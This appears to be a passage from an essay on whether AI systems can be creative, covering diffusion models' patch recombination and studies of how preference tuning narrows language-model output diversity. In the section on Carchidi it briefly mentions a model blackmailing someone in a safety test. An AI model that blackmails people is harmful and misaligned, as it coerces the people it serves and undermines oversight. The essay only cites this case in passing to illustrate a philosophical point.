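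Asking questions is another possible sign of curiosity. In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) sorted the questions that assistants asked in four collections of conversations, though people had written the assistant's side in one of them. They counted "What assumptions are you making?" as curious and "Would you like me to continue?" as not. Only 17–28% of the questions were curious. Even a curious question needn't come from a wish to know, since a teacher who already knows the answer may also ask what you are assuming. Borah and colleagues say they are measuring behaviour, not an inner state.

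Better evidence would be an agent that looks into things without being told to, and whose later choices depend on what it finds. Training for close obedience would probably make this rarer. If you ask an agent to correct one line of a program and it spends an hour reading the rest, you may have to pay for the hour, so developers have a reason to discourage it. This is an inference from Brainard's account, and she doesn't discuss it.

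### Flair without understanding

We can also explain the first carpenter's failing without appealing to curiosity. Gaut's "flair" requires some judgment in applying rules, and a plan that specifies every detail leaves no room for judgment. The third carpenter, who improvises for money, does use judgment, so her motive would not prevent her from having flair.

Gaut himself denies flair to computers because he thinks they don't understand anything. He relies on John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment from 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a book of instructions to write sensible replies to messages in Chinese. He understands none of it, and Searle concludes that a computer running a program doesn't understand anything either. The best-known reply is that the man is only one part of a system, and the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't.

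Helliwell proposes in *Can AI Create with Flair?* that skill is enough, which would avoid this dispute. Gaut lends this some support by writing in one place of "understanding or skill". Gaut says elsewhere that a skill is an ability that not everyone has, that counts as an accomplishment, and that one can practise and learn. Making music is a skill by this standard, but breathing isn't. Helliwell argues that some image generators meet all these conditions, because few algorithms can make good images, people praise the results, and the systems learn from examples and improve through repeated attempts.

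The condition of being unusual among algorithms is easy to meet. Even a program that calculates income tax meets it, since most algorithms can't do that. It is harder to call a system accomplished, because Helliwell concedes that this may require the system to be responsible for its work, which brings back the question of agency.

Skill also has to be separable from understanding, or Searle's argument will apply to both. Helliwell points out that great athletes often make poor coaches because they can't explain what they do. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard holds that understanding is an achievement that usually takes skill, which suggests that skill can come first. But the athlete's skill is largely physical, and it is harder to see how someone could be skilled at plotting novels without understanding why people lie to each other.

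Helliwell concludes only that a system could have flair without being a full agent. The blog post *AI Creativity* adds that such a system might still fail to be creative for another reason, such as producing nothing really original.

Flair is probably the easiest of these conditions to test. You could let a model revise a story until it stops, then ask readers to judge the drafts without knowing their order. A model that stops at or near the best draft can evaluate its own work, while one that keeps revising until the story is ruined is more like Gaut's chimpanzees. To test judgment, you could give the model a rule that suits most of a poem but spoils one line, and see whether it makes an exception.

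Neither Gaut nor Helliwell says how post-training would affect creativity, but their accounts suggest that it could either help or hurt. Preference tuning teaches a model which drafts people like, which should improve its skill and its ability to evaluate drafts. But if raters also penalise every departure from the instructions, the model will learn to follow them even when doing so makes the writing worse.

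### Speaking without being prompted

Brainard's complaint that ChatGPT does nothing until somebody asks resembles an argument Descartes made in 1637. He wrote that speech would reveal a machine built to look like a person. The machine might utter words when something acted on its body, but it could never arrange them in enough different ways to reply sensibly to whatever people said to it.

Noam Chomsky revived this idea in the twentieth century as the "creative aspect" of language use. Ordinary speech is unbounded, because there is no limit to the sentences we can form; stimulus-free, because our surroundings don't determine what we say; and yet appropriate, because other people can see how it fits the situation. If you and a friend are watching the rain through a window, you might say that it's raining, that your brother has got engaged, or nothing at all. The rain doesn't determine which,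 and your friend will understand you in any case.

Creativity in this sense has little to do with talent or originality. Two people having a dull conversation about buses use language creatively, and so does a bad poet.

Carchidi (2026) argues in *'Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled'* that language models lack this kind of creativity, and that people overlook this because they confuse creativity with productivity, the ability to combine a given set of elements into new structures. A short program that prints "I have one sheep", "I have two sheep" and so on is productive because it can produce new sentences forever, but it isn't creative because it has no thoughts to express.

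Most of what a language model writes is to the point, but Carchidi thinks it is to the point in the wrong way. The model writes only when it receives an input, and what it writes depends on that input. Its answers suit the situation because people have spent years shaping models to give answers they find suitable. Carchidi calls this "functional appropriateness" and uses it to explain the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4. For Carchidi, even a mathematical discovery would count only as productivity, because the model made it in response to an input.

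Raising the temperature wouldn't help, because the model's words would also make less sense, and Chomsky's concept requires freedom and appropriateness together.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Within days, agents had written more than 120,000 posts there, discussed forming a union, and founded a religion called Crustafarianism. Carchidi argues that they still depended on prompts, because people had to register them and direct them to post, and a timed "heartbeat" function then prompted them to keep taking part.

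This shows that something always has to start a model, but not that whatever starts it also determines what it writes. The prompt "Write whatever you like" ensures that a model will write but leaves nearly everything else open, and random sampling can turn it into many different coherent poems. Carchidi could answer that your friend at the window chooses what to say, whereas a random draw isn't a choice. That may be right, but it is an argument about intentions, not about whether a stimulus determines the output.

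A second difficulty is that human speech may have causes we haven't found. The philosopher Georges Rey holds that people are as "compelled" as machines. Carchidi thinks that those who say this use the word "cause" so broadly that it explains nothing, since they can name the cause of a remark only after hearing it. But he also allows that science may one day explain ordinary speech. If it does, the difference between people and models may be that we know where to look for a model's prompts.

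It is also hard to say what a model could do to pass. In Carchidi's terms, a model that does what people want is functioning, and one that doesn't is malfunctioning, even if it blackmails someone in a safety test. The closest thing to a fair test would be to leave an agent running with no task or timer and see whether it ever starts a conversation that strangers find appropriate, and whether it says different things in the same circumstances. Failure would support Carchidi's view, but even if the agent succeeded, a strict critic could still trace its behaviour to whoever left it running.

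Taken strictly, Carchidi's view implies that post-training can't suppress this kind of creativity, because base models don't have it either. If freedom from stimuli came in degrees, which Carchidi doesn't propose, training a model to follow instructions would probably reduce its freedom while making its answers more appropriate. Developers could increase an agent's freedom by rewarding it for raising things that nobody asked about, but it would have to learn to do so only when they were worth raising. Otherwise its output would become freer but less appropriate, as a model's does at a high temperature.

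## Image models that recombine patches: where novelty comes from

Another objection to creative AI is that a model can only give back what it learned. Chiang (2023), in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, compares ChatGPT with a Xerox photocopier at a German construction company. To save memory, the copier stored one copy of regions that looked alike, so its copy of a floor plan labelled three rooms of different sizes as 14.13 square metres each. Chiang thinks ChatGPT similarly keeps a compressed version of the Web and fills the gaps with plausible text. He argues that it seems original because it paraphrases. If it quoted Web pages word for word, we would see it as a slightly better search engine.

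Langland-Hassan replies that human artists also learn from other people's work, as Bob Dylan did from Woody Guthrie, and that a neural network stores no texts to cut and paste. Chiang can accept both points, since he already says the model doesn't contain the exact words. A better reply is that GPT-4 could solve puzzles that weren't in its training data. For example, it gave plausible reasons why an employee might avoid a task and later boast about it. Those answers are hard to explain as a blurry summary of existing text.

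Chiang also says he would drop the comparison once models write text good enough to train new models. Developers now commonly train on model-written text, though they usually filter it first, so this condition is arguably met. Small image models allow a more direct test of whether a model only copies, because researchers have the whole training set and can compare each new picture with it.

### How a diffusion model removes noise

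Image generators such as Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, which learn to repair images that have random noise in them. Training and generation work as follows:

1. Software takes a training image $x_0$, shrinks its pixel values towards zero and adds random noise $\eta$. The result is $x = \sqrt{a}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a}\,\eta$, where $a$ runs from 1 (a clean image) down to 0 (pure noise).
2. A neural network receives the noisy image and estimates the noise. Training reduces the average squared error of these estimates. Removing the estimated noise gives an estimate of the clean image, so people call the network a denoiser.
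3. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise, moves a small way towards the denoiser's estimate, and repeats this at lower and lower noise levels.

For a finite set of training images $x_1, \dots, x_n$, there is an exact formula for the denoiser with the smallest possible error:

$$D(x) = \sum_i w_i\,x_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp\left(-\|x-\sqrt{a}\,x_i\|^2 / 2(1-a)\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(-\|x-\sqrt{a}\,x_j\|^2 / 2(1-a)\right)}$$

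The weight $w_i$ is the probability that the noisy image $x$ started out as training image $x_i$. The ideal estimate is therefore an average of the training images, weighted by these probabilities.

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) uses a training set of two images, one all black and one all white. Say each has 10 by 10 pixels, with black as −1 and white as +1. The weights then depend only on the sum of the noisy image's pixel values. Suppose that early on, when $a$ is 0.01, the sum is 5. The white image gets 73% of the weight and the black one 27%, so the ideal estimate is an even light grey. Moving towards light grey raises the sum, which gives white still more weight. By the time $a$ reaches 0.5, even a sum of 5 would give white more than a million times the weight of black. The final image is pure white, but it would have been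 pure black if the first sum had been negative.

The same feedback applies when a model trains on thousands of photographs. A network that learned its task perfectly would return only training images, and some diffusion models do reproduce them. A model that produces anything new must therefore have learned its task imperfectly.

### Why patches produce new images

Kamb and Ganguli trace this failure to the design of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image. Because the filters are small, the estimate for each pixel depends only on the patch around it, a property called locality. The filters are also the same at every position, so shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, which is called translational equivariance.

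Kamb and Ganguli then worked out the best denoiser that obeys both restrictions, which they call the equivariant local score machine. For each pixel, it compares the surrounding patch of the noisy image with every patch of that size in the training set. It then averages the central pixels of those training patches, using the same kind of weights as before. Its equations can turn noise into pictures without any training.

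If equivariance were the only restriction, the best denoiser would only produce shifted copies of training images. Locality allows distant parts of a picture to come from different training images, but on its own it would keep each patch where it was in its original image. With both restrictions, a patch from the corner of one photograph can end up in the middle of a new picture.

In the example of the black and white images, now with patches of 3 by 3 pixels, each pixel of a finished picture is again black or white. The only rule is that it must match the majority of the patch around it. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide satisfy this rule. On a 32-by-32 grid whose edges wrap around, a training set of two images allows nearly 4.9 million pictures made of such stripes alone. Kamb and Ganguli call pictures of this kind patch mosaics.

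### How well the theory predicts trained networks

Kamb and Ganguli ran both their equations and the trained networks from the same starting noise, then compared the resulting images pixel by pixel. They tested two kinds of convolutional network, ResNets and U-Nets, on four datasets of small images. The table gives the median $r^2$ (1 is a perfect match) over 100 images for the patch theory and for the ideal denoiser, which only copies training images.

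| Training images | ResNet: patches | ResNet: copying | U-Net: patches | U-Net: copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| FashionMNIST (clothes) | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

This is impressive for a theory that predicts individual pictures, but Kamb and Ganguli fitted parts of it to the networks. The best patch size shrinks as the noise clears, down to 3 by 3 pixels at the end, and they measured this schedule from the networks because they couldn't derive it. For the U-Net trained on faces, they got the best match by dropping equivariance and keeping patches in place. That U-Net can use the whole image to determine each pixel's position, and eyes and mouths are in much the same place in every CelebA photograph.

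The theory also predicts some mistakes. Networks trained on clothes sometimes drew trousers with three legs, and the theory's equations produced three legs from the same noise. Late in the process, patches are less than about five pixels wide, so each part of the picture can become a leg regardless of how many legs there already are.

The theory matches networks with attention less closely. Attention lets each part of an image draw on every other part. On CIFAR-10, the theory's median $r^2$ for one such network was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for copying. In the largest group of pictures, the network seemed to carve a recognisable object out of the mosaic the theory predicted. Finn, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *Origins of Creativity in Attention-Based Diffusion Models*, extended the theory to a convolutional network with one attention layer at the end. They predicted that attention would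 arrange local features consistently across the whole image, and confirmed this on a dataset they designed for the purpose.

### Disputes about the cause

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, agree that locality matters but think it comes from the images. Nearby pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so a pixel's neighbours are useful for denoising it. They showed that the best linear denoiser relies on local neighbourhoods in a similar way, even though it has no convolutions, and that the pattern is very different on specialised datasets.

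Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, argue that neither explanation is enough. They trained U-Nets on the same 1,000 faces, varying how many times the network shrinks the image before enlarging it again, which affects how much of the image each output pixel depends on. With three shrinking steps, the usual number, the network generated fairly realistic new faces. With four it mostly copied the training set, and with two it produced badly distorted faces.

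Those results are compatible with the patch theory, since larger patches should produce more copying. The theory less easily explains why the faces blurred when the network had fewer channels (features computed at each position) but the same patch size. Levine and Weiss also tested networks with no locality, which passed each image through a narrow middle layer. A layer of 1,000 units reproduced the 1,000 training faces, but layers of 500 and 100 gave new, less detailed ones. So limited capacity, like locality, can prevent perfect learning.

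*Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood, 2026) found a weaker match between Kamb and Ganguli's equations and a more powerful network on CIFAR-10. The equations scored an $r^2$ of 0.66. A Wiener filter, a classical linear method that uses only the images' averages and correlations, scored 0.72, and a second trained network scored 0.93. The paper's own improved patch method scored 0.76. Its $r^2$ can be negative, so these figures may not be comparable with those in the table above, but they suggest that patches don't explain much of what powerful networks do.

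Niedoba and colleagues also cite a finding that networks trained on non-overlapping parts of a dataset often produce nearly identical pictures from the same noise. This is good evidence against simple copying, because the networks have no training images in common. The picture must come from regularities that both parts of the dataset share, which also makes it look less like one network's own invention.

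### Which kind of creativity this is

Kamb and Ganguli call the result combinatorial creativity, and it fits Boden's combinational kind if image patches count as the things combined. Boden's own examples combine ideas, which diffusion models do less reliably. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (2026) concludes that standard models struggle to extrapolate to new combinations of the conditions they were trained on. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) found that accuracy on unseen combinations stopped improving even with more training. A model that can recombine patches in many ways can therefore still fail to combine two familiar objects on request.

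The mosaics could also count as exploratory creativity, since each is a picture that the rules allowed but the training set didn't contain. They aren't transformational, because every pixel in a mosaic has the value of some pixel in the training set. Equations built from the black and white images, for example, can never produce grey.

Boden thought that the hard part for computers was discarding dull combinations. The patch equations only discard patches that don't fit their surroundings, and three-legged trousers pass that test. By the standard definition, such trousers are original but probably not creative, because they aren't much use as trousers. (They might do well in a surrealist exhibition.)

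### Whether novelty from imperfect learning counts

Developers want a generator to make new pictures that could have belonged to the training collection. The ideal denoiser is bad at this because it returns the training images, which developers already have. A network that falls short of the ideal denoiser therefore fails only at the task as the training formula defines it. Levine and Weiss similarly say that a model succeeds only if its architecture suits the kind of images it is supposed to produce.

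The starting noise is random, but the architecture and data determine what becomes of it, so the novelty is neither intended nor accidental, much like the harmony of Langland-Hassan's tuned guitar. The mosaics can count as creative if tuning is enough for creativity, but not under the agency condition, however new they are.

People also create things by learning imperfectly. A folk singer who half remembers a ballad may fill the gaps with verses better than the originals. In Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Hidden Ingredients Behind AI Creativity* (2025), the machine learning researcher Benjamin Hoover suggests that human and AI creativity may not be so different, since both assemble things from what they have encountered. One difference is that the singer can recognise a better verse and decide to keep it. Drawing on Heidegger, Shakeri argues in *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) that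 AI systems have no internal resources for questioning the objectives they optimise. If so, a network may depart from its training objective, but not because it has judged another objective to be better.

### Limiting a model to one domain

In *Creativity in AI as Emergence from Domain-Limited Generative Models*, Chutaux (2026) proposes that creativity emerges when a model learns from a bounded world, such as the art of one century. Chutaux gives it four components: the conventions of the period, the model's internal organisation of what it has learned, the patterns it can recombine, and chance deviations. An equation adds these together, with weights on the first three, but Chutaux doesn't measure any of them or intend the total as a score, so it is hard to see what result could count against the equation.

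In the accompanying experiment, Chutaux trained a generative adversarial network on eighteenth-century European paintings, and its pictures stayed close to the originals. A second network also received sentences from the period's literature, and over time it produced abstract shapes and fields of colour unlike anything in the paintings. Chutaux sorted the pictures by eye, without any measure of novelty, so some of the abstract ones may simply result from poor training. Both networks were also limited to the same century, so comparing them can't show whether the limit made a difference. Testing that would require comparing the same model trained on one century and on several.

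The diffusion experiments give some reason to doubt that a narrow domain is enough to produce novelty. An ideal denoiser trained on one black and one white image, about as narrow as a domain can be, makes nothing new. When Levine and Weiss trained networks on a thousand faces, some produced copies and others produced new faces, depending on the network.

### Why the result doesn't carry over to alignment

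None of this shows what preference tuning does to language models. Kamb and Ganguli studied small image models without preference tuning, and, as Quanta Magazine points out, language models don't rely on locality and equivariance. Part of the puzzle still applies to language models, because one that had learned its training text perfectly would only recite it. But something else must prevent that, and the patch theory doesn't explain what. Preference tuning also changes a model's objective, not its architecture. Researchers have to compare language models before and after tuning to find out whether it makes their outputs more or less varied.

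## One hundred invented customers: creativity measured as diversity

Mohammadi (2024), in *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B, a small language model that Meta released in 2023. Mohammadi, a business school researcher, had noticed that chat models invent strikingly similar customers for marketing exercises. The paper defines creativity as the ability to produce outputs with high "syntactic and semantic diversity", or variety in wording and meaning. It concludes that RLHF reduces creativity, and suggests using base models for fiction and marketing. Both models are now long out of date, but people still draw the same conclusion, as West and Potts did from newer models a year later.

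### The three experiments

In the first experiment, each model invented 100 customers, one at a time, with a name, age, gender, nationality, ethnicity and Myers-Briggs personality type (one of 16). It also wrote each customer's review of a coffee machine that connects to a smartwatch. The base model's customers ranged from under 10 to nearly 70 years old, and about 80% were male. The chat model's customers were all between 28 and 35, most often 32, and nearly all were women. They loved the coffee machine, while some of the base model's customers complained that their coffee went cold.

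To compare the reviews, Mohammadi turned each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm then sorted the embeddings into clusters.

In the second experiment, each model continued the words "Grace Hopper was" 200 times. (Hopper was a computing pioneer and US Navy admiral.) Mohammadi scored how similar the texts were, from 0 for no words in common to 1 for the same words in the same proportions. In the third, each model wrote 100 continuations of "Steve is the CEO of a startup company". Mohammadi used entropy to measure how evenly the models spread probability over the most likely next tokens.

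| | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality types among 100 customers | 16 | 6 |
| Clusters of review sentences | 14 | 6 |
| Average similarity of texts about Grace Hopper | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Average entropy per token | 1.48 bits | 0.96 bits |

All four results point the same way, though two are weaker than they look. The base model's reviews "This product is great", "This coffee machine is great!" and "This product is so cool!" fall into three different clusters but hardly differ in meaning. The similarity score for the Hopper texts depends on shared words, so it can't distinguish a new fact from a new phrasing.

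Mohammadi requested the customers one at a time because each customer in a single list would depend on the ones before it, and a long list might not fit into the amount of text the model can handle at once. But that dependence might have made the customers more varied, because the model could make each new customer different if the earlier ones were in its input.

### What the entropy figures mean

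Entropy measures how uncertain a random draw is. For each token, Mohammadi took the five likeliest candidates, with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_5$, and computed

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{5} p_j \log_2 p_j$$

The result is in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The first contributes 0.5 bits, the second 0.464, and the other three 0.332 each, for a total of 1.96 bits. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the total is 0.65 bits. The total would be 0 if the model were certain of the next token, and would reach its maximum of 2.32 if all five tokens had a probability of 0.2.

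Mohammadi argues that variety in wording is necessary for variety in meaning, and that the low-entropy chat model therefore "is incapable of producing semantically diverse outputs", but this doesn't follow. A model could start by choosing among four different lives for Steve, with equal chances, and then recite the chosen one word for word. That choice carries 2 bits of entropy, which averages 0.03 bits per token over 64 tokens, the longest continuation the experiment allowed. This is far below the chat model's 0.96, yet the model can produce four different stories. Another model could have high entropy at every token and only ever swap synonyms, such as "started" for "founded".

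The chat model's entropy isn't low in absolute terms. At 0.96 bits per token, 64 tokens have about 61 bits of entropy, as much uncertainty as a choice among more than two quintillion equally likely texts. Many of those texts may say the same thing, but entropy doesn't measure whether they do.

### Attractor states

The chat model's texts about Grace Hopper fell into four groups, including a biographical sketch and a numbered list of interesting facts. Mohammadi then tried to steer the model away from its usual texts. One text gave Hopper's date and place of birth, then began the next sentence with "She was". Mohammadi changed this to "She was not" and let the model continue. It generated a few words to which it would normally assign a low probability, then returned to one of its usual texts.

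Mohammadi compares these texts to attractor states, which a system returns to after a small push, as a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. The base model reportedly didn't behave like this even at low temperatures. If so, preference tuning does more than lower the temperature.

The evidence for this is weak, because Mohammadi gives examples but doesn't count how often the chat model returned to a usual text. Returning to one also isn't necessarily a defect, since a human biographer completing a sentence that began "She was not" would probably also return to Hopper's programming languages by the next sentence.

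### Why random text would score highest

None of Mohammadi's measures assesses the quality of an output. If you chose 100 customers' personalities by rolling a 16-sided die, you would get all 16 types about 97% of the time. Two texts made of random words would have a similarity close to 0, which is a better score than the base model's 0.16.

Random text also gets the highest possible entropy. A model that drew every token at random from Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 would have an entropy of about 15 bits per token. Taken literally, the top-five formula would give this model a score near zero, because the five tokens would have almost none of the probability between them. If you rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, the score is 2.32 bits, the maximum for five tokens. By this definition of creativity, no model could be more creative than one that produces gibberish, or what Kant called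 original nonsense.

The base model's writing was coherent, but some of its variety came from mistakes, such as inventing customers under ten, who rarely buy coffee machines. Mohammadi writes that both models gave correct information about Hopper, yet one of the base model's texts has her graduating from the "University of New York" in 1928, although she studied at Vassar College. The chat model made mistakes too. It gave her birthday as 9 November in one text and correctly as 9 December in another, which made its texts slightly more diverse.

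The experiments don't measure originality either, since Mohammadi compared the outputs only with each other. Adding a 60-year-old man who hates his coffee machine to a group of 32-year-old women who love theirs makes the group more diverse, but he isn't a new idea. Market research doesn't require new ideas anyway, because invented customers are supposed to resemble real ones. The chat model's customers clearly don't. The base model's might not either, but Mohammadi didn't compare either group with data on real customers.

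### Whether RLHF was the cause

Mohammadi explains the narrowing with an example in which a model suggests names for a chatbot. "Jeepiti" gets a reward of 1 and "Chats and Giggles" a reward of 0.4. The two names start equally likely, but a simplified training rule raises the probability of "Jeepiti" to 73% after one update and 83% after two. Mohammadi says real PPO works differently and has safeguards against this, including the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

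The penalty was light for Llama 2. Meta's report, *Llama 2* (2023), gives the penalty's weight, $\beta$, as 0.01 for the 7B model. Under the first section's formula for the ideal model, if two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by only 0.05, the one with the higher reward ends up 148 times as likely as the other. Meta stopped training after a few hundred rounds, so the chat model may not have reached that ratio, but RLHF could still have narrowed its outputs.

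Mohammadi's comparison of the base model with the chat model can't show whether RLHF narrowed the outputs, because Meta did much more than RLHF between the two. It first fine-tuned the base model on public examples and 27,540 examples of its own. Then it had its largest model write several answers to each prompt, used a reward model to pick the best, and trained the smaller models, including the one Mohammadi tested, to imitate them. PPO came last. Other researchers have tested the stages separately to study which one narrows the outputs.

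Mohammadi also suggests that the model couldn't learn a good mixture of answers from "only 4,000 labels". That figure is wrong, as *Llama 2* reports that Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons between pairs of answers.

Meta also tested diversity, using 10 creative and 10 factual prompts with 25 answers to each. On factual prompts such as "What is the capital of ...?", the model learned to give the same answer even at high temperatures. On creative prompts such as "Write a poem", raising the temperature still produced more variety, much as it did before RLHF. Mohammadi's second experiment used the prompt "Grace Hopper was", which is closer to the factual kind. Meta's results suggest that the chat model would vary least on such prompts, and variety is least useful there. The invented customers are better evidence because that task has no correct answer.

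Finally, Mohammadi ran both models at a temperature of 1. Meta found that its RLHF model needed a temperature of 1.2 to 1.3 to get the best answer out of 10 to 100 attempts. A higher temperature might have narrowed the gap, though perhaps not by much.

### The case for diversity

Diversity makes more sense as a measure of populations than of creativity in general. If you want a model to stand in for a thousand survey respondents, a thousand copies of one sensible person are useless. You can see the fault only by looking at the answers together, because each may be fine on its own.

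Mohammadi's best argument about preference tuning is that a rater who prefers "time is a river" to a clumsier metaphor can't know that the model gives everyone else the same one. The preference data therefore don't count this repetition against the answer. The reward depends only on the prompt and the answer, although people might also care how often the model gives that answer.

A useful measure of diversity in a population should exclude differences that are only noise. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) tried to find such a measure for conceptual diversity, the differences between individuals' ideas of the same thing. In an earlier experiment, each person had twice chosen the colour they most associated with each of 199 words. If one person chooses the same yellow both times for "optimism" and another chooses the same blue both times, they have different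 ideas of optimism. If both choose at random, each person's two choices differ from each other as much as they differ from the other person's, and there is no sign that their ideas differ.

Murthy and colleagues therefore scored populations by the gap between these two kinds of variation. The human participants scored 15.82. The researchers then asked language models the colour question, simulating 150 people by varying the prompt or sampling repeatedly, and all the models scored far lower. Models with preference tuning scored 0.495 lower on average than their counterparts without it. This effect is real but equals only about 3% of the human score, so most of the gap between models and people must have some other cause.

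A second task used questions such as "Is a finch more similar to a whale or a penguin?" A statistical model then estimated from the answers the probability that a population had more than one concept of each word. For humans, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for American politicians. Most language models scored lower than humans on this task too, and preference tuning lowered the probability by a further 0.079. In both tasks, though, Google's Gemma with preference tuning was no less diverse at some temperatures than the version without it.

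This design comes closer than Mohammadi's to isolating the effect of preference tuning, because in most of its comparisons both models had already learned to follow instructions. Starling was made by giving Openchat more preference tuning, so the two differ by one step. But Zephyr-Mistral and Mistral-Instruct were trained separately from the same base model, and differences between their training examples could also affect diversity. In most pairs, the preferences came from an AI model, not from people.

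Murthy and colleagues had to drop Llama-2-7B, the only base model in the study, from both tasks because too many of its answers were invalid. Mohammadi found this same model more creative than its chat version. It may well have had more varied associations with "optimism", but it could not reliably answer with a colour.

Their measure of noise is also imperfect. The formula for the colour task averages the size of the gap for each simulated person, ignoring its direction, so a person who chooses two similar or two very different colours by chance raises the score. This may help explain the odd finding that putting irrelevant or scrambled sentences before the question increased diversity more than telling the model to be, say, a nurse of a certain age from a certain town. The scrambled sentences probably didn't give the model a richer set of ideas about optimism.

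### The same answers from different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that when one model repeats itself, asking several helps less than you might expect. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots, chose 100 of them, and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times. They reported detailed results for 25 of the models.

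In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. Random pairs from the full set of answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Changing the sampling method and raising the temperature to 2 reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61% of pairs still scored above 0.8.

Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a metaphor about time, the 25 models produced 1,250 answers that formed two visible groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to describe a range of phone cases. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

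The random pairs are only a rough guide to the scale, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, because answers to the same request share a subject. A better comparison would be with 50 people answering the same request, and quite a few of them might also say that time is a river. Even so, a shared subject doesn't easily explain word-for-word matches between models.

The study provides little evidence about alignment, however. Jiang and colleagues hadn't yet tested base models, didn't study the quality of the answers, and say they can't establish the cause. The models may have learned from the same web pages or from each other's outputs. The paper lists alignment among the causes of lost diversity, but it takes this from earlier work, including that of Murthy and colleagues, so citing the paper as new evidence that alignment is to blame counts the earlier evidence twice.

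Jiang and colleagues also found a way preference tuning could make the problem worse. They had 25 people rate each of several hundred answers and compared the ratings with reward models' scores. The scores matched the ratings less well when people considered the answers about equally good. If a reward model scores one of two equally good answers a little higher, preference tuning will shift probability towards it even though it is no better. Some of the drop in agreement is a statistical effect, since correlations tend to shrink when the ratings cover a narrow range. Jiang and colleagues didn't train a model with these rewards to see whether its answers became more alike.

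### Better stories that are more alike

The repetition matters more when people build on what a model gives them. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) randomly assigned 293 people to write an eight-sentence adventure story alone, with the option of requesting one story idea from GPT-4, or with the option of requesting up to five. Each idea was three sentences long, and the writers couldn't copy and paste it. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had had help.

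The raters scored each story's novelty and its usefulness, meaning whether it suited its young readers and might become a publishable book. Stories by people who could request one idea scored 5.4% higher for novelty and 3.7% higher for usefulness than stories by people writing alone. With up to five ideas, the gains were 8.1% and 9.0%. The stories also became more similar to others in their group, by 0.87 points on a scale of 0 to 100 with one idea and 0.72 with up to five. These increases are small, but the similarity scores of all the stories people wrote alone fell within a range of about 8 points.

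The stories had become more creative by the standard definition, because raters found them both more original and more useful. The same experiment also showed less variety among the stories, so they had become less creative by Mohammadi's definition.

Stories can be rated more novel even as they become more alike, because each rater read only six stories, two on each topic. If GPT-4 gives many writers the same idea about a ghost ship, a rater who sees it once may find it surprising, while an editor who reads all 293 stories will notice the repetition.

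Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by accepting the help, but if all writers accept it, readers get a narrower range of stories. Before writing, the participants took a common creativity test in which they listed ten words as different from each other as possible. Those who scored lowest gained most from the help, with up to 10.7% more novelty, while those who scored highest gained almost nothing. This fits a meta-analysis cited in *Creativity beyond the isolated mind*, which found that the benefit of working with AI depends on the relative strengths of the person and the system.

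Polyak and Balkhyoor suggest in *Before the Prompt* that writing prompts may itself make people's work more alike. A prompt forces people to put a vague idea into words before it has developed, and they may learn to choose ideas that are easy to describe. A writer who asks for "a haunting but hopeful scene about memory" has already settled for something quite conventional. This may often happen, and Polyak and Balkhyoor propose testing it by making some people wait before they write a prompt. But prompt writing can't explain what Doshi and Hauser found, because their writers only clicked a button that sent GPT-4 the same request each time for a given topic.

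Doshi and Hauser's result also can't show that alignment made the stories alike, because they used only GPT-4 after post-training. A base model might have given the writers more varied ideas, or ideas so poor that the writers ignored them.

### Writing with a base model and a tuned one

An earlier experiment did include a base model. For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 writers to produce 300 short essays on questions like what students should learn at school. The writers wrote 100 essays alone, 100 with GPT-3, a base model, and 100 with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. With either model, writers could press a key to see five possible continuations, then accept one, edit it or ignore them all.

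Padmakumar and He summarised each essay as a list of key points and measured how much essays on the same topic overlapped. The average overlap was 0.1536 for essays written alone, 0.1578 with GPT-3 and 0.1660 with InstructGPT. Only the increase with InstructGPT, about 8% over writing alone, was statistically significant. Nobody would notice an increase that small from reading two essays, but it might matter if millions of people used the same model.

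Writers relied on both models about equally, accepting suggestions about 70% of the times they asked for help. GPT-3 wrote slightly more of the final text (36% against InstructGPT's 32%), but the five continuations that InstructGPT suggested were nearly twice as similar to each other as GPT-3's. The parts that people wrote themselves were no more repetitive than before, so InstructGPT seems to have made the essays more alike by adding similar text, without changing how people wrote the rest.

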